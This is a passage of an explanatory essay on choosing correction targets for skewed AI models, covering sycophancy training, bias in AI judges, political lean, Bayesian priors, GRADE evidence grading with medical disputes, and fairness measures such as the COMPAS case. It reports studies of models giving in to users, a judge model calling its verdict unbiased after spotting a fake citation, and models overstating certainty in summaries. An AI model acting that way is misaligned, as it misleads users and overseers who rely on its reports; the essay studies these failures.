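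Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, found the same trade-off in training. They taught Llama 3.1 8B to keep correct answers when a user objected without giving a reason. On a fact-checking dataset, the trained model gave in 33 points less often, but it also corrected its own mistakes about 50 points less often when shown good evidence. But on questions about little-known people and things, the same kind of training improved both behaviours. Training for both behaviours together helped, but it still failed to improve both in 7 of 16 combinations of model and dataset. A developer who measures only how often the model gives in won't notice the trade-off.

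A related risk affects models that grade other models' answers. In *The Judge Can Debias Itself*, Yin, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave three such judges pairs of answers in which the wrong one had a feature that could make it look better, such as greater length or an invented citation. Asking the judge to criticise its first verdict for bias and then reconsider improved results in 20 of 21 combinations of model and bias. For invented citations, warning the judge beforehand worked better. It raised Claude Opus 4.6's accuracy from 79% to 91%, compared with 84% for self-criticism. When criticising its own verdict, the judge often identified the citation as fake but still labelled the verdict unbiased.

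These are large gains for a few extra lines of prompt. But in the citation test, the answer with the citation was always the wrong one. A judge that penalized every citation would do very well on this test, but would also mark down an answer that cited a real trial. A fairer test would include true citations and check that the judge still gives them weight.

### Testing political lean by accuracy

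Checking a model's accuracy can reveal a political lean without requiring a decision about where the centre is. Many political arguments depend on predictions that people can later check, such as whether unemployment will rise under a new president or whether crime will fall after a change in the law. People on the left and right tend to err in opposite directions on such questions. If a model's errors regularly match those of one side, it has a skew, and the correction should aim for what actually happened.

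A simple version gives each question j a political charge c, which is large when left- and right-leaning forecasters expect different things, and each forecaster i a lean b:

error of forecaster i on question j = cⱼ × bᵢ.

Suppose the charge is +1 for "Will unemployment rise under this Republican president?", −1 for the same question about a Democrat and 0 for "Will it rain in Paris tomorrow?" A model with a lean of 0.1 will put the first probability 10 points too high, the second 10 points too low and the third about right. Its average error is zero, so a test that ignored the charges would miss the lean. With enough past forecasts from many forecasters, a statistician can estimate the charges and leans together, then subtract the predicted error from new forecasts, even when the outcomes aren't known yet. The correction is large for the two unemployment questions and zero for the rain question.

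Unlike a zero target, this test doesn't penalise a model for agreeing with the side that turns out to be right. It needs many questions, because each one resolves only as yes or no. Detecting a lean that shifts probabilities by 5 points would take roughly 400 independent questions with near-even chances, and questions about a single presidency are rarely independent.

Partisans would also fight over which questions go on the list. Someone whose case against a policy rests on a doubtful claim about its effects has a reason to keep that claim out of the test. Testers could draw questions at random from a pool to which all sides contribute, or they could use only topics that nobody objects to and assume that the model leans the same way on other topics. That assumption is risky, since Grok gave left-leaning answers to many American questions but leaned right on transgender rights.

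Official statistics can also be disputed. In August 2025, President Trump dismissed the head of the agency that publishes American employment figures after a weak jobs report. Testers can settle how forecasts will be scored by naming the source in advance, but forecasters are then predicting what the agency will report rather than actual unemployment. A forecaster who distrusts the government may expect unemployment to be higher but the published figure to understate it, and these two expectations could partly cancel out in the forecast.

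Even a perfectly accurate model can have a political skew. It might forecast a tax cut's effects on growth and inequality equally well, but mention only growth when someone asks whether the cut is a good idea. The test is therefore good at finding only the part of a political skew that consists of factual mistakes.

### Who sets the prior?

The most common objection to Bayesian methods is that the prior is subjective. In *Understanding Bayesian analysis of clinical trials*, Taylor, Puxty and colleagues (2025) take this objection seriously and give the standard advice to justify the prior and repeat the analysis with several others. They describe a study of a machine that adds oxygen to the blood of patients with failing lungs. The study's strongly enthusiastic prior had the weight of an imaginary trial of 100 patients in which the treatment cut the risk by a third. Its strongly sceptical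 prior had the weight of an imaginary trial of 264 patients in which the treatment had no effect. A prior stated this way is easier to dispute than an expert's hunch, because a reader can argue, for example, that 264 patients is too many.

If the conclusion changes with the prior, the evidence isn't yet conclusive. *Interpreting Randomized Controlled Trials* sets the standard that a completed trial should have enough data to convince both sceptics and enthusiasts. A model can apply the same standard by giving one answer when reasonable priors lead to the same conclusion and a range when they don't. After one trial of the migraine remedy, it could say that the result is promising but that, if 1% is a fair prior, most remedies with a similar record have failed.

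The labels "sceptical" and "enthusiastic" can mislead. *Bayesian adaptive design for pediatric clinical trials* analyses a trial of Botox in children with a sceptical prior, which has a mean of 0 and a spread of 0.5, and an enthusiastic one taken from adult results, which has a mean of 0.20 and a spread of 0.10. If the children's trial had a standard error of 0.20, its result would get 86% of the weight under the sceptical prior and only 20% under the enthusiastic one, so new evidence would shift the sceptical prior much more easily.

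A developer might let a language model choose the prior. Zou and Liu (2026), in *When Do LLM-Elicited Priors Help?*, asked models to guess how strongly various features predict an outcome, such as the price of a house, and used the guesses as prior means where data were scarce. Compared with the best priors centred on zero, the guesses clearly improved predictions on one of four main benchmarks, cutting the error by 5.8% on New York housing data newer than the model's training. They helped slightly on two others and raised the average error on the fourth. Across 18 further problems, they helped on six and hurt on four. Using the data to set the prior's strength cut the harm from a wrong guess, measured against a standard weak prior, to about a quarter. A model's guess is therefore a reasonable starting point if it can be overridden by the evidence.

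### Which comparison class?

A prior of 1% or 30% has to come from a record of similar cases, but any case can be grouped with others in many ways. The migraine remedy is a herbal product, a pain treatment and a treatment that somebody thought worth testing in a proper trial, and each of these classes has its own success rate. Roth and Tolbert (2025), in *Resolving the Reference Class Problem At Scale*, repeat an example about a rodeo where only 10 of the 1,000 people attending paid. Nine of the ten former boy scouts there paid, as did two of the three Canadians. Alfred is the only Canadian former boy scout. The probability that he sneaked in is 99%, 10% or 33%, depending on whether he is counted as an attendee, a former boy scout or a Canadian.

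The choice of prior can affect the corrected estimate as much as the evidence does. *A proposal for informative default priors scaled by the standard error* (2020) estimates a prior from 178 late-stage drug trials that divides weak results by only about 1.2. This would reduce the effect of 0.7 that van Zwet and colleagues shrank to 0.24 to only about 0.6. Some of the gap arises because the two methods build their priors differently, but late-stage drugs have also passed earlier testing, which justifies a more favorable prior than the average treatment would get.

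Switching to another target doesn't avoid the reference class problem. The philosopher Alan Hájek argues in *The reference class problem is your problem too* that versions of it affect all the main interpretations of probability, including those that treat probabilities as personal degrees of belief.

Roth and Tolbert accept that nobody can solve the reference class problem for a single case such as Alfred's, but argue that it shrinks when a model makes many predictions. Suppose two models use different reference classes and disagree about 200 treatments. One gives the treatments an average 60% chance of working, and the other gives them 20%. If 110 of the 200 (55%) work, the second model was badly wrong about that group, and its developer can correct it. Repeating this removes large disagreements one group at a time. The method needs outcomes, so it suits drug approvals and hospital readmissions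 but can't help with a remedy that nobody will test again.

### Counting the same evidence twice

A model that reads two news stories about one migraine trial and treats them as two trials will raise its estimate from 1% to 72%, when it should have raised it only to 14%. A developer who uses expert consensus as the prior can easily make the same mistake. If the experts who expected an effect of 0.30 had already seen the trial's result, combining their view with that result counts the trial twice. The developer needs to know what the experts thought before they saw the result.

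Questioning a model repeatedly also adds little evidence. Zou and Liu found that the errors in their models' guesses were correlated at 0.92 to 0.99 across repeated answers, rewordings and two companies' models. Averaging 20 answers was no more accurate than using one. Treating the answers as independent would steadily increase confidence in the same mistake.

Selecting evidence causes a similar error. Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, show mathematically that someone who updates by Bayes' rule, but receives only examples chosen to fit their current hypothesis, grows more confident without getting closer to the truth. A model that searches for studies supporting the user's theory would make the user overconfident in this way, and could do the same to itself. The remedy is to ask how the evidence was selected. If a company publishes only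 its successful trials, a published success is much weaker evidence than the trial's 5% false-positive rate suggests.

### The developer's own skew

That adjustment leaves a lot to the developer's judgment. Suppose the developer decides that trials of herbal remedies are so badly run that their real false-positive rate is 20%. The likelihood ratio falls from 16 to 4, and a prior of 50% rises to 80% instead of 94%. The lower figure may well be right. But if the developer makes this adjustment for herbal remedies and not for drugs, without evidence that the drug trials are better, they have added their own skew to the target, and it looks like rigour.

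Fixed rules for weighting studies help, and medicine's formal grading systems are one attempt at them. A developer can also choose the weights before seeing which conclusion they support. A simple check is to swap the names of the treatments and see whether the same study gets the same weight.

Another option is to learn the weights from data. *AGORA* (2026) does this for panels of AI judges. It uses the table of their scores to estimate how far to trust each judge, and gives uninformative judges little influence. This prevents the developer from favouring particular judges, but a table of scores can't reveal a skew that nearly all the judges share, and the one judge without it might look unreliable. To find a shared skew, the developer needs evidence from outside the panel, such as the result of a trial that none of the judges had seen.

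## How medicine ranks evidence, and the disputes over the ranking

Medicine has the most developed public rules for drawing a conclusion from a set of studies, so a developer who wants fixed weights for evidence could start with them. Doctors have argued about these rules for decades, and a developer can learn from their arguments what the rules leave out.

The most widely used system is GRADE (Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development and Evaluation). More than 100 organisations have adopted it, including the WHO and Cochrane, a network of researchers that publishes systematic reviews, which gather and assess all the studies on a question. *Completing 'Summary of findings' tables and grading the certainty of the evidence* (Schünemann, Higgins and colleagues, 2024) sets out the procedure for Cochrane's reviewers, who rate the certainty of evidence, which is how confident they are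 that an estimated effect is close to the true one.

### How GRADE works

The starting level depends on the type of study. Randomised trials start at high certainty, because assigning patients by chance tends to make the treated and untreated groups alike in everything but the treatment. Observational studies, which compare people who happened to receive a treatment with people who didn't, start at low certainty, because the two groups may differ in other ways. For example, people who take vitamins may also exercise more.

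Reviewers can then lower the rating for five reasons.

| Reason | Example |
|---|---|
| Risk of bias | Patients who know they got the real drug report less pain |
| Inconsistency | Trials give very different results and nobody can explain why |
| Indirectness | The trials enrolled adults, but the question is about children |
| Imprecision | So few patients took part that the treatment could plausibly help or harm |
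| Publication bias | Companies publish their successful trials and keep quiet about the rest |

Each problem usually lowers the rating by one level, or by two if it is very serious. Publication bias can be severe. *Core GRADE 4* (Guyatt, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes 74 trials of antidepressants registered with the US drug regulator. The regulator judged 38 of them positive, and 37 of those were published. Of the 36 with negative or questionable results, 22 were never published and 11 were published as if they were positive.

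Reviewers can also raise the rating, mainly for observational studies. A treatment that at least halves or doubles a risk may raise the rating by one level, and one that changes the risk more than fivefold may raise it by two, because hidden differences between patients are unlikely to explain so large an effect. Babies who slept on their fronts had about 4.5 times the odds of sudden infant death, which justifies one level. An effect that grows with the dose can also raise the rating, though it can mislead. The more coffee people drank, the more often they developed pancreatic cancer, but smoking was the cause, and heavy smokers drank more coffee. Schünemann and colleagues also allow a higher rating when the likely biases would have hidden the effect rather than created it.

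The result is one of four levels of certainty: high, moderate, low or very low. High certainty means reviewers are very confident that the true effect is close to the estimate. Low certainty means the true effect may be substantially different from the estimate, and very low certainty means it probably is.

Reviewers grade the evidence for each outcome separately, so one set of trials can receive several ratings. Schünemann and colleagues give the example of nine trials of compression stockings on long flights. The stockings cut the risk of a symptomless deep-vein clot by about 90%, with high certainty. The evidence on clots near the skin was of moderate certainty, because the plausible results ran from a large reduction to a small increase. The evidence on swelling was of low certainty, partly because nobody had validated the way the trials measured it. A model that called the evidence for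 flight stockings "strong" without naming the outcome would overstate the evidence on swelling.

These rules leave a lot to judgment. Guyatt and colleagues see no definitive way to choose the number of serious flaws that makes a trial high-risk. They describe three teams that set the threshold at one, two and three flaws respectively.

Deciding what to recommend is a separate step, in which a panel compares benefits with harms, considers how much patients' wishes vary and may take cost into account. According to *Core GRADE 7* (Guyatt, 2025), panels should generally make strong recommendations only when certainty is high or moderate. Except in special circumstances, low certainty leads to a conditional recommendation, meaning that the right choice may differ from one patient to the next. MAGICapp's *When to make strong recommendations based upon low or very low confidence in effect estimates*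 lists five exceptions, including when a treatment might save someone who would otherwise die.

A rating on a single scale can't distinguish the size of a treatment's effect from how certain that effect is. A model's rating of +0.3 could mean that the treatment certainly helps a little, or that it might help a lot and might do nothing.

### Should plausibility count?

GRADE doesn't raise or lower its certainty ratings based on a treatment's plausibility. If five trials of a new antibiotic and five of a homeopathic remedy are equally good and have equally clear results, they get the same rating. *Protocol for the practice guideline for traditional Chinese medicine preventive treatment on insomnia disorder* specifies GRADE for rating the guideline's evidence.

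Homeopaths dilute a substance so far that usually none of it is left. A remedy marked "30C" has been diluted to one part in 100 thirty times in a row, which leaves one part in 10⁶⁰. If the maker started with 6 × 10²³ molecules, the chance of finding even one in the same volume of the finished remedy would be about 6 in 10³⁷.

Trials of homeopathy often come out positive. In *Are the clinical effects of homoeopathy placebo effects?* (2005), Shang and colleagues matched 110 placebo-controlled trials of homeopathy with 110 of conventional medicine. In both groups, small and badly run trials showed larger benefits. The team then compared odds ratios, where anything below 1 favours the treatment, using only the larger, higher-quality trials. The ratio was 0.58 for conventional medicine and 0.88 for homeopathy. The 95% confidence interval for homeopathy ran from 0.65 to 1.19, which includes 1,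 so the remedies may have done nothing.

That result rested on eight trials. Lüdtke and Rutten (2008) pooled all 21 of the higher-quality homeopathy trials, including the small ones, and got 0.76, with an interval from 0.59 to 0.99, which is barely statistically significant. Someone who looks only at the trials has to argue about which size cutoff is fair, but someone who also considers what chemists know about dilution can accept either figure, since slightly flawed trials of plain water or sugar could easily produce both.

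David Gorski, a surgeon, and Steven Novella, a neurologist, argue in *Clinical trials of integrative medicine* (2014) that evidence-based medicine undervalues basic science, and that trials of treatments that almost certainly cannot work mainly produce false positives for promoters to quote. The earlier calculation, in which one positive trial raised a 1% prior to only 14%, supports their point about false positives, and homeopathy's prior should be far lower than 1%.

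Suppose that, before any trials, the probability that a remedy works is one in a million. If the trials are sound, five independent positive results, each multiplying the odds by 16, would raise it to about 50%. But if there is one chance in 1,000 that the trials share a flaw that would make all five positive whether or not the remedy works, together they multiply the odds by only about 330, which raises the probability to about one in 3,000. When a treatment is that implausible, positive results are more likely to come from a flaw in the trials than from a remedy that works.

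The philosophers Federica Russo and Jon Williamson go further, arguing in *Interpreting Causality in the Health Sciences* (2007) that establishing a cause takes evidence of a mechanism as well as evidence that the supposed cause changes how often the effect occurs. This seems too strong as a strict requirement. Surgeons used ether from the 1840s without knowing how it worked, though anyone watching an operation could see that it was effective.

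Relying on a plausible mechanism has also killed patients. Irregular heartbeats after a heart attack predict death, so doctors in the 1980s prescribed drugs to suppress them. The drugs did suppress the irregular beats, but in a later large randomised trial, 63 of the 755 patients on two of these drugs died, compared with 26 of the 743 on placebo.

Whether there is a plausible explanation of how a treatment works should count for little in judging whether it does work. A conflict with well-tested chemistry should count for more. Homeopathy, for example, could work as its makers describe only if a great many other experiments were wrong.

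The opposite complaint is that the rules require trials where common sense is enough. Smith and Pell (2003) made it in the best-known joke of this dispute. They searched for randomised trials of parachutes, found none, and suggested that the keenest supporters of evidence-based medicine volunteer for one. Under GRADE, though, an effect as large as a parachute's would raise observational evidence by two levels, from low to high. Guyatt and colleagues also accept that some treatments, such as adrenaline for anaphylactic shock, work so obviously that nobody has thought a formal study worthwhile.

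Few treatments work as obviously as a parachute. Hayes and colleagues (2018) found 35 medical practices that had been compared to parachutes in print. Researchers had registered or run trials of 22 of them, and only six showed a clear benefit. The same year, Yeh and colleagues ran a randomised trial in which volunteers jumped from parked aircraft, an average of 0.6 metres above the ground, and found that parachutes made no difference.

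Suppose a user asks whether homeopathy works. If the target is zero in the sense of equal treatment, the model would devote half its answer to the case for homeopathy. If the target is zero on a scale from harmful to highly effective, the model would say "no effect", which is correct only by luck, because it would say the same about parachutes. A consensus target works well here if the panel consists of doctors and scientists, but a developer who chose experts by their credentials in the subject would get the wrong answer, because homeopaths have the most training in homeopathy. With an evidence-weighted target, the model would say that homeopathy works no better than placebo and could explain why another positive trial wouldn't change much.

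### What an inconclusive review means

Cochrane's *Do physical measures such as hand-washing or wearing masks stop or slow...*, updated in January 2023, covers 78 randomised trials of ways to slow the spread of respiratory viruses. Six of them compared wearing masks in the community with not wearing them, and used laboratory tests to confirm infections. The pooled risk ratio was 1.01, or almost no difference, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.72 to 1.42. The result is therefore consistent with anything from a 28% lower risk of infection with masks to a 42% higher risk.

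Many commentators announced that masks don't work. The review's lead author, Tom Jefferson, told an interviewer that there was no evidence that they made any difference. In March 2023, Cochrane's editor-in-chief, Karla Soares-Weiser, called the commentators' reading "inaccurate and misleading" in *Statement on 'Physical interventions to interrupt or reduce the spread of respiratory viruses' review*. She said that the results were inconclusive and that the trials had tested programmes to promote masks rather than the masks themselves. In the trial with the most weight, 42.3% of the mask group wore masks, as did 13.3% of the comparison group.

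The effect of those figures is easy to work out. Suppose that a mask cuts its wearer's risk by 30% and protects nobody else. The trial would find a risk ratio of

(1 − 0.423 × 0.3) / (1 − 0.133 × 0.3) ≈ 0.91,

which is a reduction of only 9%. The pooled trials were much too imprecise to tell that from nothing.

Jefferson's side also has a case. A government deciding whether to run a mask campaign wants to know how well campaigns work when people who ignore them are counted too, and the trials address that question directly. In June 2024 Cochrane announced that it was no longer seeking changes to the review's summary and abstract. *Cochrane U-turn on masks*, a post from Jefferson's side in the newsletter Trust the Evidence, accuses the editor of undermining the review under outside pressure.

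Some of the confusion came from the wording. Cochrane's reviewers conventionally write "probably" for moderate certainty and "may" for low. The abstract states that masks "probably" make little or no difference to flu-like illness, but the plain-language summary uses "may" for the same nine trials. The moderate rating for laboratory-confirmed infections is also open to question. Under the handbook's rough guide, reviewers may downgrade for imprecision when the confidence interval extends below 0.75 or above 1.25, and this interval does both. The reviewers also judged most of the trials to have a high or unclear risk of bias. Two downgrades would have lowered the certainty to low and changed the wording to "may make little or no difference", which would have been harder to turn into a headline.

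A zero target is dangerous here because it can make a model repeat the commentators' mistake. On a scale of effectiveness, 0 means that masks do nothing, but a model may also give 0 when it doesn't know whether they work. The two answers should be worded differently, and a correction based only on the number can't distinguish them.

A consensus target would probably lead the model to recommend masks in crowded indoor places, as many health agencies did later in the pandemic. In early 2020, the same target would have led it to discourage masks for healthy people, because the WHO and the CDC didn't recommend them then, and the WHO was denying that the virus was airborne.

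An evidence-weighted target would include laboratory tests of how well masks filter particles and non-randomised studies. Science Feedback, a fact-checking organisation, argues that this wider evidence favours masks. Suppose it suggests that promoting masks cuts infections by 10%, with a spread of 0.10 on the logarithmic scale statisticians use for ratios. Combining that with the six trials by the shrinkage formula gives a reduction of about 7%, and about an 80% chance that promotion helps at all. A sceptic whose prior was centred on no effect would still estimate no effect. A model should therefore tell the user that promoting masks may help a little and that the trials can't settle whether it does. It should treat whether a well-fitting mask protects its wearer as a separate question.

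### Does low certainty argue against a treatment?

Puberty blockers are drugs that delay puberty. Some doctors prescribe them to young people with gender dysphoria, the distress that can come from a mismatch between a person's gender and their recorded sex. Some of these patients later take oestrogen or testosterone. Reviewers broadly agree about how certain the evidence is, and the dispute is over what follows from it. England's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence rated the certainty very low in 2020. *Interventions for Transgender and Gender-Expansive Youth* (Dopp, Peipert and colleagues, 2024), a review from the research organisation RAND, rated it low or very low for every outcome.

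The paediatrician Hilary Cass, who led a four-year review of England's youth gender services, concluded in 2024 that the evidence was "remarkably weak". Researchers at the University of York reviewed 103 studies for her, rated two as high quality and 58 as moderate, and used all 60. Some of her critics wrongly claimed that her team had discarded 98% of the studies. After her report, the UK banned new prescriptions of puberty blockers to under-18s for gender dysphoria outside research.

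People who favour restriction argue that doctors shouldn't give children a treatment with possible lasting effects, including on bones and fertility, until someone has shown that it helps. Hughes (2025), writing for the Macdonald-Laurier Institute, a Canadian think tank, cites the agreement among the systematic reviews. People who hold this view put the burden of proof on the treatment, as with a new drug, and say that a child may not be able to judge what she is giving up.

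Cass herself wants a trial and warns that more children will come to harm without one, according to Wetherill's *Hilary Cass says Pathways trial crucial for children's health* (2026). The trial, called Pathways, stopped in February 2026 after the medicines regulator raised concerns and advised a minimum age of 14. *Puberty-blockers age plan blasted* (Evangelicals Now, 2026) reports that the minimum is now 11. In July the High Court rejected a challenge from campaigners and let the trial go ahead, according to Wetherill's *Puberty blockers trial can go ahead as court throws out challenge* (2026).

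Gordon Guyatt, who helped create GRADE, reads low certainty differently. "Low-quality evidence doesn't mean it doesn't work," he told a reporter, as quoted in The Advocate. "It means we don't know." He and colleagues at McMaster University in Canada had reviewed the evidence on puberty blockers, hormones and chest surgery and found mostly low or very low certainty. The reviews were funded by the Society for Evidence-Based Gender Medicine (SEGM), a group critical of these treatments for young people. In an August 2025 statement, which Gender Clinic News' *Activist-biased medicine?* quotes and criticises, they called it "unconscionable" to forbid doctors to provide the care and wrote that respect for patients' autonomy matters most when certainty is low.

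Supporters of access add that waiting isn't neutral, because puberty also causes permanent changes. They also say the standard is applied selectively. Mother Jones points out that many common treatments, including cancer drugs, rest on low-quality evidence.

SEGM replied that the McMaster team seemed to give patients a right to any treatment, whatever its risks. Guyatt called this nonsense. City Journal argues that the statement puts autonomy above the duty to do no harm, and that the researchers gave in to political pressure. Even if pressure explains the timing of the statement, their reading of GRADE could still be right.

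Australia has since applied GRADE to the question and reached a different policy from Britain's. In November 2026 its National Health and Medical Research Council (NHMRC) published draft advice with a conditional recommendation that doctors can consider puberty blockers for young people who want them, have started puberty and are assessed as suitable. Wisbey (2026), in *Landmark review backs puberty blockers for Australian youth*, quotes the draft's warning that a decision to "wait and see" may harm a young person's health. In England, the health service has consulted on ending routine hormones for under-18s. TransActual (2026), a campaign group, argues in an open letter that the evidence reviews behind the plan are at risk of bias.

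Both camps tend to misstate what low certainty means. Opponents often treat weak evidence of benefit as evidence of no benefit. NHMRC's *Frequently asked questions* describes low certainty as uncertainty about the "precise size" of some benefits or harms. This is milder than GRADE's standard wording, under which the true effect may be substantially different from the estimate, so it could be zero. A low-certainty rating is not by itself a reason for or against the treatment. The policies differ because people disagree about which mistake is worse, who should decide for a fifteen-year-old, and whether the default should be to treat or to wait. More trials could narrow the first disagreement but not the other two.

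A model with a zero target would describe both positions at equal length. That suits the question of whether a state should ban puberty blockers, but a parent who asks what they do to bone density needs an answer rather than a summary of the debate. With a consensus target, the answer would depend on the country, because Australian and British authorities disagree and major American medical societies have supported access. The model should report that disagreement rather than average the positions.

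An evidence-weighted target requires a separate estimate for each outcome. Doctors know that the drugs suppress puberty because they have used them for decades in children who start puberty too early. The effect on distress years later is much less certain, so the model should give a wide range. It could then explain which values would favor treating and which would favor waiting, given that range, without choosing for the family.

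### How well language models grade evidence

Language models can already do much of the work of a systematic review. In *Automation of Systematic Reviews with Large Language Models*, Cao and colleagues (2025) used OpenAI's models to repeat and update 12 Cochrane reviews in two days. They estimate that this would have taken people about 12 years. The system also found eligible studies that the original reviewers had probably missed.

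Judging the studies is harder. Eisele-Metzger and colleagues (2025) had Claude 2 assess the risk of bias in 100 randomised trials with Cochrane's own tool. Claude's overall rating matched the published one for 41% of the trials, and Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.22. The tool may explain part of this disagreement, since Guyatt and colleagues note that human reviewers using it often disagree with each other.

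In *Can Large Language Models Match the Conclusions of Systematic Reviews?* (2025), Polzak, Lozano and colleagues gave 24 models the studies behind 100 reviews and asked what the studies showed. The best models agreed with the human experts a little over 60% of the time. Bigger models weren't consistently better, and extra training on medical texts made the results worse. All the models were less sceptical of low-quality findings than the experts were.

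Models also tend to drop uncertainty when they summarise. *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025) compared 4,900 summaries from ten models with the original texts. Models would turn "the drug was effective in these patients" into "the drug is effective", or a finding into advice. In a direct comparison, the odds of a summary containing such broad claims were nearly five times as high for models as for people. Asking the models to be accurate made the problem worse.

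Developers have replaced all these models with much stronger ones, so the scores are little use for judging what a model can do in late 2026. The kind of error still matters for anyone planning a correction, because it is a skew in certainty. A model can estimate a treatment's effect correctly and still express far too much certainty about it, and moving the estimate toward zero or toward the experts' average wouldn't fix that. Using Cochrane's convention, a program can test whether a model writes "may" where the reviewers rated the evidence low and "probably" where they rated it moderate. The developer would have to check the reviews too, because the mask review used both words for one result.

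## Fairness measures that demand different corrections

Courts, banks and hospitals use models to estimate how likely a defendant is to commit another crime, a borrower to default or a patient to fall ill. The skew that worries people most is a gap between groups, such as higher risk scores for Black defendants than for white ones. To correct it, a developer has to decide how large the gap should be, and three common answers lead to different corrections.

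Equal average scores requires each group to get the same average rating, so the target gap between groups is zero. If a model only labels people "high risk" or "low risk", the equivalent is to label the same share of each group high-risk, which statisticians call statistical parity.

A developer who aims for equal error rates wants the model to have the same false-positive rate and the same false-negative rate for both groups. The false-positive rate is the share of non-reoffenders the model labels high-risk, and the false-negative rate is the share of reoffenders it labels low-risk.

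Calibration within groups means that predicted probabilities match actual rates in every group. If 100 Black defendants and 100 white defendants are all given a 60% chance of reoffending, about 60 in each group can be expected to reoffend.

### The COMPAS dispute

In 2016 ProPublica, an American investigative news organisation, examined COMPAS, a program from the company Northpointe that scores defendants from 1 to 10 on how likely they are to reoffend. The score depends on a questionnaire that covers topics such as earlier arrests, work and family, but not race.

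ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* describes how reporters obtained scores from Broward County, Florida, and searched public records for new offences over the next two years. The county used the scores mainly to decide whom to release before trial. The reporters counted a score of 5 or more as high-risk.

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Number of defendants | 3,696 | 2,454 |
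| Share who reoffended | 51% | 39% |
| False-positive rate | 45% | 23% |
| False-negative rate | 28% | 48% |
| Share who reoffended among those labelled high-risk | 63% | 59% |

Among people who didn't reoffend, COMPAS had labelled 45% of Black defendants high-risk but only 23% of white defendants. ProPublica concluded that the program was biased against Black defendants.

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, recounts the replies to ProPublica. Northpointe pointed to the positive predictive value, the share of people labelled high-risk who reoffend. It was 63% for one group and 59% for the other, so a high-risk label was about equally reliable for both. Other critics of ProPublica found that COMPAS was also well calibrated, meaning that Black and white defendants with the same score reoffended at similar rates.

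The error rates still matter to the people who are misclassified. Chouldechova considers a rule under which a high-risk label adds a fixed amount of time to a defendant's sentence. If it added 12 months, then among defendants who weren't going to reoffend, Black defendants would serve about 2.6 months more, on average, than white defendants.

All these figures also depend on arrests, because ProPublica's records show who went back to jail, not who committed a crime. If the police are quicker to arrest Black people for the same behaviour, part of the 12-point gap in reoffending comes from policing, and a score calibrated to arrests would reproduce that part.

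### Why the measures conflict

ProPublica and Northpointe were both right about the numbers, and arithmetic prevents almost any program from satisfying both of them.

Take a group of N people and let p be its base rate, the share who will reoffend. Write FPR and FNR for the false-positive and false-negative rates, and PPV for the positive predictive value. The program correctly labels pN(1 − FNR) people high-risk. For each of them, it wrongly labels (1 − PPV)/PPV others. With a PPV of 0.6, for example, there are two false alarms for every three correct labels. Multiplying these two quantities gives the number of false alarms, and dividing by the (1 − p)N people who won't reoffend gives Chouldechova's identity:

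FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR).

If two groups have the same positive predictive value (PPV) and false-negative rate (FNR) but different base rates, their false-positive rates must differ. Suppose each group has 1,000 people, a PPV of 0.6 and an FNR of 0.4.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Will reoffend | 500 | 300 |
| Correctly labelled high-risk | 300 | 180 |
| Wrongly labelled high-risk | 200 | 120 |
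| False-positive rate | 200/500 = 40% | 120/700 ≈ 17% |

A developer who wants labels to be equally reliable would not change this program. A developer who wants the same share of each group labelled high-risk would have to add 200 high-risk labels in group B or remove 200 in group A. Equal error rates are harder to achieve. The developer could raise group B's false-positive rate to 40% by wrongly labelling another 160 people, but this would help nobody and cut group B's PPV to 39%. Raising the cutoff for group A would wrongly label fewer people, but the program would miss more of those who will reoffend.

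If the positive predictive value were 0.6 and the false-negative rate 0.4 for both groups, Broward County's base rates would give false-positive rates of about 42% for Black defendants and 26% for white defendants. The difference in base rates could therefore account for most of the gap ProPublica found.

*Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) proved a similar result for scores that are probabilities. It considers three conditions: scores are calibrated within each group, people who will reoffend have the same average score in both groups, and so do people who won't. No method can meet all three unless it predicts perfectly or the groups have equal base rates.

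The reasoning is short. In a calibrated group, the average score equals the base rate p. If people who will reoffend have an average score of y, and people who won't have an average of x, then

py + (1 − p)x = p, so x = p/(1 − p) × (1 − y).

Two groups with different base rates can have the same x and y only if prediction is perfect, with y = 1 and x = 0. A calibrated group's average score equals its base rate, so two calibrated groups with different base rates cannot have the same average score.

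The exceptions are of little practical help, since nobody predicts crime perfectly. When base rates are equal, a model can always meet the conditions by giving everyone the same score, but then the scores don't help a judge identify who is dangerous. Approximate fairness doesn't avoid the problem either, because Kleinberg and colleagues show that a method can nearly meet all three conditions only if its predictions are nearly perfect or the base rates are nearly equal. The theorem also applies to a judge who estimates the risks herself.

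### People, coins and rooms

If the measures can't all hold at once, perhaps some of them aren't requirements of fairness. Brian Hedden (2021) argues for this in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness* with a thought experiment. Everyone gets a random coin, labelled with its true chance of landing heads, and is randomly assigned to room A or room B. The task is to predict whose coin will land heads. The obvious method is to predict heads if the label is above 0.5. This method ignores the rooms, and no other method could be expected to do as well.

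In room A, 12 people have coins labelled 0.75 and 8 have coins labelled 0.125. In room B, 10 people have coins labelled 0.6 and 10 have coins labelled 0.4. If the coins land heads exactly as often as labelled, ten people in each room get heads, so the base rates are equal. But room B's coins are harder to predict. If we predict heads for every coin labelled above 0.5, the false-positive rate is 30% in room A and 40% in room B, the false-negative rates are 10% and 40%, and the positive predictive values are 75% and 60%.

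Hedden checks eleven measures, and the method violates every one except calibration within groups. Since the method is plainly fair, he concludes that the other ten aren't requirements of fairness. He allows that unequal error rates can be evidence that something is wrong. But the problem may be how a court uses the scores, or the society that produced the different base rates, in which case changing the scores may not be the best remedy.

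Viganò, Hertweck and colleagues (2022), in *People are not coins*, reply that the thought experiment leaves out what makes risk scores troubling. A coin's label describes that particular coin, since somebody could toss it thousands of times. COMPAS has to estimate a defendant's risk from what similar people did, because nobody can release him thousands of times. They argue that this conflicts with a right to be treated as an individual, so such predictions may have to meet further conditions, such as equal error rates.

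This is a good reason not to apply Hedden's conclusion directly to COMPAS, but a weaker argument for equal error rates. A defendant who objects to being judged by other people's behaviour would still be judged that way if the error rates were equal.

A model could achieve calibration within groups just by assigning everyone their group's base rate as a score, and Hedden himself thinks calibration is probably not sufficient for fairness.

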